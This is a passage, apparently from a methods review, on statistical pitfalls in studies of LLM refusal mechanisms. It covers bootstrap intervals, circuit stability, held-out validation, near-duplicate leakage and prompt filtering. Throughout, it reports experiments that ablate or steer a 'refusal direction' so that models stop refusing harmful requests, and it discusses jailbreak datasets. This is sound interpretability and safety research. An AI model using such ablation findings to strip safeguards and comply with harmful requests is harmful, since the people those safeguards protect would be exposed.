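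All these intervals treat the direction and the selected edges as fixed. The range from 39% to 64% therefore applies only to one set of edges, in one model, on harmful prompts like those tested. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu note that their discovery method returns one high-scoring circuit rather than a unique one. Restoring the refusal direction's component recovered most of the lost refusal signal, but they say this is "not a claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional".

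### Variation between training runs

Some studies also have to account for randomness in training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether the ablation of a refusal direction still worked after further training. They measured refusal on the same 100 harmful prompts at three checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and calculated how much of the reduction remained:

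preservation = (original rate − rate after training) / (original rate − rate after ablation)

For Llama-3 8B, refusal fell from 98% to 4% after the ablation and rose to 45% after training on example replies. Preservation was therefore 53/94, or 0.56. To find its interval, the researchers redrew prompts 10,000 times, using the same prompts for all three checkpoints in each resample. The interval ran from 0.46 to 0.66.

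This interval doesn't show whether another training run would give the same result. The researchers therefore repeated one condition five times, training an ablated Qwen3 14B by reinforcement learning from the same starting checkpoint. The five refusal rates were 13%, 14%, 15%, 15% and 16%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

For comparison, redrawing prompts in this condition gave an interval of 8% to 21%, or a standard error of about 3.5 points. Adding the variance between runs to the variance from prompts would widen that interval by only about 5%. However, five runs give a rough estimate, and if the rates follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation between runs could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.3 points. The repeated runs also come from a condition in which training barely changed the refusal rate. Glass and colleagues did not report repeated runs of training on example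 replies, which restored far more refusals.

### One hundred resampled circuits

Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped circuit discovery by resampling each dataset 100 times, repeating the whole discovery procedure on each resample, and comparing the resulting circuits. The average Jaccard index across models and tasks was 0.561. For two circuits of equal size, this means about 72% of the edges in each also appear in the other.

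The average index ranged from 0.33 for Llama-3.2 1B Instruct on the greater-than task to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verb agreement. The researchers suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable, based on at least 100 resamples. Of the eight combinations of model and task they list, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement reached this level, and the next highest score was 0.69. They describe the threshold as tentative and advise reporting the instability of circuits that fall below it.

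A fixed threshold is harder for small circuits to meet. Some circuits in the study had only seven edges. If two of these each have one edge the other lacks, they share six of the eight edges found in either, so their index is 0.75, which is below the threshold.

The result also depends on the dataset. Circuits from freshly generated datasets had an average index of 0.79. For Llama-3.2 1B on the name task, the index was 0.39 with bootstrap samples and 0.86 with fresh datasets. The circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts with bootstrap samples and 15% with fresh datasets. In theory, bootstrap samples should vary about as much as fresh samples of the same size, so such a large gap suggests that the data differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts.

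A better scoring method can also make circuits more stable. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a larger dataset and discovered a circuit from each. When they replaced the usual gradient-based scores with a more principled version, overlap between the four circuits increased or stayed about the same, and they remained about as faithful. So a low index doesn't necessarily mean the model itself works differently on different samples.

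### Does low overlap matter?

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same job, as in the copying experiment described earlier. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude from it that a discovery method picks one of many interchangeable circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) goes further, with a theorem that, under certain assumptions, completely separate circuits can exist for the same task, which would give them a Jaccard index of zero.

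Whether this matters depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that a certain set of edges is sufficient for refusal, the existence of other sufficient sets does not contradict that claim. But if she claims to have found the edges the model uses, an index of 0.33 is a serious problem, because half the edges in her diagram might be missing from one based on another sample.

A researcher might still find a stable part of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues point out that their index gives every edge equal weight, so important edges could recur even when minor ones change. In a larger set of 330 GPT-2 circuits, for which they varied both the data and the method, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and only a few appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the discovery and keeping the edges that most runs select.

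Similar average scores are not enough to show that circuits are interchangeable. The bootstrapped circuits in the study by Méloux and colleagues disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average, and two circuits with that error rate could fail on different prompts. A more convincing test would run circuits from several resamples on the same held-out prompts and count how often they produce the same result.

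The test should also keep only the selected edges. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the discovery method rejected. In the copying experiment, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so circuits that were poor on their own could seem equally good.

### Intervals that are too narrow near 0% and 100%

If a model refuses 100 out of 100 prompts, every resample also contains 100 refusals, because the bootstrap only redraws observed outcomes. The bootstrap interval therefore runs from 100% to 100%, whereas the exact interval runs from 96.4% to 100%.

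In Glass and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1 8B, for example, the refusal rate was 1% both after the ablation and after reinforcement learning, so preservation was 1.00, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. The zero width implies that no prompt's outcome changed between the two checkpoints. But even if none of 100 random prompts changed, up to 3.6% of the prompt population could still have changed. If all of those prompts had returned to being refused, preservation would be about 0.96.

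The problem remains when there is one exception. For the 63 refusals out of 64 in the unmodified Qwen model, the methods give:

| Method | 95% interval for the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 95.3% to 100% |
| Wilson | 91.7% to 99.7% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 91.6% to 99.96% |

The bootstrap interval excludes a population refusal rate of 92%. But at that rate, about 3% of samples would contain at least 63 refusals, so the data do not rule it out at the usual level. A researcher should use the Wilson or exact interval for a rate like this and keep the bootstrap for results that have no suitable formula.

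An exact interval also depends on which unit is counted. Suresh and colleagues asked each model to describe 176 images in four slightly different ways, and none of the 704 requests produced a refusal. The upper limit on the refusal rate is 0.5% if the 704 requests are treated as independent, but 2.1% if each image counts once.

### When there are too few groups

Redrawing whole groups is the right approach for related data, but it can be unstable when there are few groups and the outcome is rare. Burnat and Davidson tested whether OLMo-3's later training had changed the effect of evaluation framing on harmful compliance. A standard regression that accounted for the 20 groups of replies gave a p-value of 0.025.

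They then resampled the 20 requests 1,000 times, keeping all 84 replies to each request (42 from each version of the model), and reran the regression each time. In each resample, they divided the difference between the new and original estimates by the new estimate's standard error. The p-value is the share of resamples in which this ratio was at least as extreme as the original test statistic. It rose to 0.18. The corresponding p-value for refusal rose only slightly, from 0.050 to 0.062.

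Harmful compliance was much rarer than refusal in the trained model. It occurred in only 48 of 840 replies, and 29 of those came from a single request. About 36% of resamples (0.95^20) left out that request and so lost most of the harmful replies, which made the standard errors erratic. The regression failed in 26 resamples, and the researchers excluded those resamples.

Burnat and Davidson keep the p-value of 0.025 as their main result. They attribute the 0.18 to a known weakness of the method with rare outcomes, and point out that the estimated effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples. This is a reasonable defence of the effect's direction but a less convincing one of the p-value, because the regression's own standard errors are also unreliable with 20 groups, as they say elsewhere. Excluding the failed resamples also removes some of the evidence of instability. Counting them as extreme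 results would raise the 0.18 to about 0.20. The researchers plan a study with 480 requests, which would give a much firmer answer than any reanalysis of these 20.

### Prompts that nobody sampled

Bootstrap resamples contain only the kinds of prompts in the original sample, so the interval doesn't account for kinds that were left out. Suppose an ablation stops 58 of 64 refusals of direct harmful requests, with a bootstrap interval from 83% to 97%. Suppose also that 40% of refusals in the target population are for lack of ability, and the ablation stops only half of those. The population average is then about 74%, well outside the interval, because all 10,000 resamples consist entirely of direct harmful requests.

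Circuit studies that use sentence templates have the same problem, because resampling prompts from the tested templates cannot show whether an intervention works on other templates. Similarly, the intervals Suresh and colleagues report for each instruction's effect cover variation between images but not between wordings, because they used only one wording of each instruction.

A researcher who draws 64 prompts at random from the whole target population has about a 4% chance of missing a kind of prompt that makes up 5% of it. She is certain to miss that kind if she draws from a benchmark that leaves it out.

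## What does validation on held-out prompts prove?

Held-out prompts are prompts that a researcher did not use to compute a direction or circuit, or to choose among candidates. A good result on them shows that the finding is more than an accident of the prompts used to produce it. Whether it shows anything further depends on how much the held-out prompts differ from the original ones.

### Why the three sets must be separate

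A direction always looks good on the prompts it came from. Suppose a researcher splits 64 harmless prompts at random into two groups of 32 and subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. The groups do not really differ, so the resulting direction is pure noise. If activations vary equally along 100 dimensions, the gap between the groups along this direction, measured in within-group standard deviations, is about:

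√(2 × 100 / 32) = 2.5

A cut-off halfway between the groups would sort about 89% of the 64 prompts correctly, but only 50% of new ones.

Selection adds a second bias. A model with 32 layers and five usable token positions offers 160 candidate directions. Suppose that ablating any of them truly stops 80% of refusals, and that the researcher tries each on 32 prompts. If the results are independent, one candidate has a 0.08% chance of a perfect score (0.8^32), so the chance that at least one of the 160 gets 32 out of 32 is 12%. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

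| Best score among 160 candidates | Probability |
|---|---|
| 32 of 32 | 12% |
| 31 of 32 | 56% |
| 30 of 32 | 31% |
| 29 of 32 or lower | 1% |

The highest score among the candidates averages 30.8 out of 32 selection prompts, or 96%. On new prompts, the candidate with that score would stop 80% of refusals, the same as every other candidate. Using 128 selection prompts would lower the average highest score to about 89%, which is still above the true rate of 80%.

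Real candidates are not independent, because directions from neighbouring layers are often similar and the researcher tests them all on the same prompts. A prompt that the model keeps refusing lowers every score. If all 160 candidates gave identical results, the best score would average 80%, with no bias. If they behaved like 10 independent candidates, it would average 90%. Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. A separate test set, like the 100 prompts that Arditi and colleagues kept for the final measurement, removes the part due to luck.

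Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, describe the same error in brain imaging as "double dipping", or using the same data to select something and then to measure it. They picked brain locations using all of their scans, and only then divided the scans into training and test halves. They could apparently tell from activity at those locations which of two tasks a person was doing, with over 90% accuracy. The same analysis did equally well on random numbers. When they picked the locations using only the training half, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object the person was viewing.

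Kriegeskorte and colleagues' test half was useless at first because they had already used it in the selection. A refusal researcher would make the same mistake if she chose a layer using all her prompts and split them afterwards. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008. They did not conclude that the main claims of all those papers were wrong, since some distortions may have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

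### A ladder of held-out tests

Test prompts can differ from the extraction prompts in several ways, and each supports a different claim.

| Held-out test | What success supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same dataset | The effect holds for prompts collected in this way | Whether it depends on the dataset's topics or style |
| Paraphrases | It does not depend on the exact wording | Other requests |
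| A new dataset | It holds for another author's choice of prompts | Kinds of refusal missing from both datasets |
| A kind of refusal left out of extraction | It reaches that kind | Other kinds left out |
| A new language | It reaches that language | Languages the model knows less well |
| A new model | It occurs in that model too | Models of other sizes and designs |

Success on a more demanding kind of held-out prompt does not guarantee success on less demanding kinds. For instance, researchers usually test a new language with translations of the same requests, so these tests don't show whether the result holds for other kinds of request.

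*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) examines how signals for particular categories of harm affect refusal, and repeats its main results on a second sample of 100 prompts. The results on the two samples agree closely, so they are not due to a chance selection of prompts. However, this is the weakest kind of held-out validation, because both samples come from Alpaca and contain the same sort of everyday instruction.

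Yeo and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on plain harmful and harmless requests could tell plain harmful requests that the model refuses from disguised ones that it answers. For Llama-3.1 8B, a detector that used all the activations was right on 97% of the plain requests but only 3% of the disguised ones, because it put nearly everything in the same class. A detector that used only the features they had linked to refusal was right on 83% of the plain requests and 66% of the disguised ones, so a test on plain requests alone would have made the worse detector look better.

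### What happens on a new dataset?

The clearest measurements of this rung come from detectors that read a model's activations to identify harmful or malicious prompts. Researchers often score these detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, other attacks and ordinary text. Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applies the same procedure to 29 datasets, and *False Sense of Security* (2025) also compares familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

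| Study | New prompts, familiar datasets | Unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fomin, Llama-3.1 8B | AUC 0.997 | AUC 0.912 |
| *Latent Undertow*, best detector | AUC 0.998 | AUC 0.918 |
| *False Sense of Security* | Accuracy above 98% | 15 to 99 points lower |

Across the four main models that Fomin tested, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than leaving out whole datasets. One reason is that six of his datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a detector could get the right answer just by recognising the dataset. Another classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. This doesn't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed the two classes.

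Many refusal studies have the same weakness because they take harmful prompts from AdvBench and similar collections and harmless ones from Alpaca. Ablation studies are partly protected, since removing a component that only encodes the style of AdvBench should not stop a model from refusing. The direction found by Arditi and colleagues also worked on a separate harmful benchmark. The risk for ablation studies is therefore probably lower than the detector results suggest. Those results apply more directly when a researcher uses a refusal direction to predict which prompts a model will refuse.

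### New languages and new models

A researcher has to test necessity and sufficiency separately on each rung. Removing the English refusal direction stopped nearly all refusals in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. When Ivanova added the direction instead, the refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 75% to 99% in Belarusian, but only from 12% to 59% in Bashkir and from 8% to 57% in Tajik.

The evidence for necessity in the last two languages also comes from few prompts. Of 572 harmful requests, the model refused about 69 in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik before the ablation, so the ablation could remove refusals only on those requests. Ivanova adjusts for this by dividing each rise in compliance by the largest rise possible. By that measure, ablating the Belarusian direction produced just 13% of the possible rise in Bashkir, although the model complied with 90% of requests afterward.

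To validate a result on a new model, researchers usually repeat the whole procedure and find a new direction in that model, which tests whether the method works there. They can also carry the old direction over unchanged, but this makes sense only for closely related models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took this approach with detectors of harmful requests in four model families. The detectors separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well in two successors of each base model as in the base model itself, even though further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. But they did much less well on an independent set of prompts, where they flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful.

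### Leaving out one kind at a time

In leave-one-kind-out validation, the researcher sets aside one kind of refusal, computes the direction from the others and tests it on the kind she set aside. She repeats this for every kind. Each time, she also has to choose the layer again without using the kind she set aside, or she will be testing the direction on data that helped select it.

In an invented study with six kinds and 40 test prompts of each, the table shows how many refusals an ablation stops:

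| Kind of refusal | All six kinds in extraction | This kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 39 | 38 |
| Fraud | 38 | 37 |
| Malware | 39 | 39 |
| Privacy | 37 | 36 |
| Medical advice | 36 | 35 |
| Missing information | 33 | 9 |
| Total of 240 | 222 (93%) | 194 (81%) |

The ablation stops only 9 of the 40 refusals for missing information, or 23% (Wilson interval 12% to 38%), although the pooled result is 81% (75% to 85%). This gap would not have shown up in the first column, because a direction can cover refusals for missing information when its extraction prompts include some. The researcher can claim that the direction carries over between these kinds of safety refusal, but not that it carries over to refusals in general.

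A single bad result among many kinds of refusal may be chance, for the same reason that the best of many candidates tends to look better than it is. Suppose an ablation stops 80% of refusals of every kind, and a researcher tests it on 44 kinds with 10 prompts each, as in SorryBench. On average, it would stop about 5 of the 10 refusals in the worst-scoring kind. The researcher should retest that kind on new prompts before calling it an exception.

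Categories of harmful prompts can also overlap. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for parameters that help a model produce harmful replies and tested whether those found for one category also matter for others. A request for malware that steals personal data belongs to both malware and privacy, so they excluded such prompts when they used one category to test the other. Removing the parameters found for any one category substantially reduced harmful replies in nearly all the others. The test prompts also came from a different dataset, so the experiment tested generalisation to a new category and a new dataset at once. However, it concerns how models produce harmful text, and the mechanism for refusing could be organised differently.

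Yeo and colleagues compared features across seven categories of harm. Suppressing the features common to all seven weakened refusal more than suppressing those specific to a category. But every category helped determine which features were common, so none was held out. A stricter test would find the features common to six categories and suppress them on prompts from the seventh.

A paper with room for a full table doesn't need to average results over kinds of prompts. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which trains models to refuse selected categories, lists the refusal rate for every combination of trained and tested category and marks the matching ones in bold. Readers can then see which results involve a category the model wasn't trained to refuse.

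### Near-duplicate prompts

Leakage occurs when information from the test prompts influences extraction or selection. Removing identical prompts does not prevent leakage if the two sets still contain nearly identical ones.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured how similar the prompts in two popular harm datasets are to one another. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to any other prompt in the set reached a threshold. For comparison, they used equally large samples of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

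| Dataset | Similarity threshold | Duplicated | Duplicated in GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.85 | About 89% | About 6% |
| AdvBench | 0.95 | Over 45% | – |
| AdvBench | 0.99 | Over 11% | – |
| HarmBench | 0.85 | 16% | 3.5% |

The right threshold is debatable, since two requests can share most of their words and still be for different things. But people who work with these datasets have noticed the same problem. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner describes many AdvBench prompts as differing only superficially, and another makes a similar complaint about BeaverTails, a larger collection.

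AdvBench has 520 prompts. Suppose a test prompt has four near-duplicates in the dataset. If a researcher draws 128 prompts at random for extraction, there is about a 68% chance that she draws at least one of the four. To prevent this, she can group near-duplicates and then assign each whole group to extraction, selection or testing.

Arditi and colleagues do not describe a check for near-duplicates between their sets. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu split their questions by identifier, which keeps copies of the same question in one set but can put similar questions with different identifiers in different sets. A test on a new dataset is usually safer, but Golchin and Wetter point out that later benchmarks have often used AdvBench and HarmBench as source material, so a new dataset may still contain prompts from older ones.

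Leakage probably does little harm to a difference in means, because one near-duplicate among 128 extraction prompts contributes less than 1% of its class average. Leakage matters more for methods that can fit individual prompts closely, such as a detector with thousands of adjustable weights.

Near-duplicates also make a test set smaller than it looks, even if none of them leaks. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, checks for them by comparing the eight-character sequences that questions share. Of 200 questions, 38 were redundant, all from one of the four source datasets. That left 162, so an interval that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. *FUSE* also compared the 200 questions with 298 prompts from another part of the framework and found no close matches. A refusal study needs this second check between its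 extraction and test sets.

### Filtering changes the population

Researchers who study what produces refusals often discard prompts that the model answers. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), for example, the model refuses all 100 harmful extraction prompts and all 100 test prompts, so the results apply only to prompts that this model refuses.

Karne measured how far activations extended along a refusal direction and set a threshold that only 1% of harmless prompts exceeded. The model answered 340 of the 647 harmful requests in their indirect wording. Among those it answered, 27% exceeded the threshold, compared with 94% of those it refused. The rate for all 647 requests was therefore about 59%, but a study that kept only refused prompts would have reported 94%.

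Filtering can also remove whole kinds of refusal. Yeo and colleagues began with 11 categories of harm and kept the seven in which the model refused more than 80% of requests. Their comparison therefore leaves out the categories where the model refuses less reliably, which might involve a different mechanism.

The same filter can keep different prompts in each model or language. Wang and colleagues filtered each language separately, removing harmful prompts with a negative refusal score before drawing the extraction sets. The models often comply in Yoruba, so the requests left there are probably more blatant than those left in English. A difference between the Yoruba and English directions could then come partly from the requests.

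Keeping only prompts on which an intervention worked is riskier because it excludes the failures, but it does no harm during discovery if the final test includes them. To find the circuit that carries the effect of steering against refusal, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used 64 prompts, chosen from 96, on which steering had turned a refusal into compliance. They then tested the circuit on 64 other prompts. Steering the whole model lowered the refusal rate on these from 98% to 3%, and steering through the circuit alone lowered it to 9%, which includes every prompt on which the circuit failed.

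To report a filter, a researcher can give the number of prompts left after each step, as in this invented example:

| Step | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Drawn at random from the benchmark | 500 |
| Left after keeping one from each group of near-duplicates | 400 |
| Refused by the model before the ablation | 300 |
| No longer refused after the ablation | 270 |

The ablation stopped 90% of the model's refusals, but it turned a refusal into an answer on only 68% of the 400 distinct prompts, because the model had already answered 100 of them. Both figures are correct, and each needs its own description. The researcher should also run the ablated model on those 100 prompts to check whether it now refuses any. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* usefully sorts prompts into four groups by whether the model should refuse them and whether it does. Publishing the size of each group before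 filtering would show readers what the filter removed.

### Would preregistration or a sealed test set help?

Even a separate test set becomes less reliable if a researcher keeps using it to choose between versions of a method. Suppose she tries 20 versions on the same 100 test prompts, and each version's true rate of stopping refusals is 80%. If the results are independent, the best version will score about 87% on average. Scores can be inflated in the same way across a field when many groups use one public benchmark and publish the methods that do well on it.

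Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the results. For a refusal study, the plan would name the target population, the filter, the scorer, the rule for choosing a layer and the result that would count as failure. This would make it harder to drop an awkward kind of refusal or change the scorer after seeing the results. But preregistration works less well here than in medicine, where the data do not exist until the trial is run. Anyone can run an open model on a public benchmark in an afternoon, so readers cannot tell whether a researcher already knew the answer when she registered the plan.

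A sealed test set solves that problem if someone else writes the prompts and scores the method once. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did part of this by dividing their questions before they ran any circuit experiment, although they held all the sets themselves. The main drawback is that a sealed set is hard to reuse, because each published score reveals something about its contents and developers may train on the prompts if they leak.

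Independent replication may be the easier safeguard. A second group needs only new prompts and access to the same model to test a published direction. It would learn most by testing kinds of refusal that the first group left out, since a sealed set made up entirely of direct harmful requests would miss the same cases as the original study.
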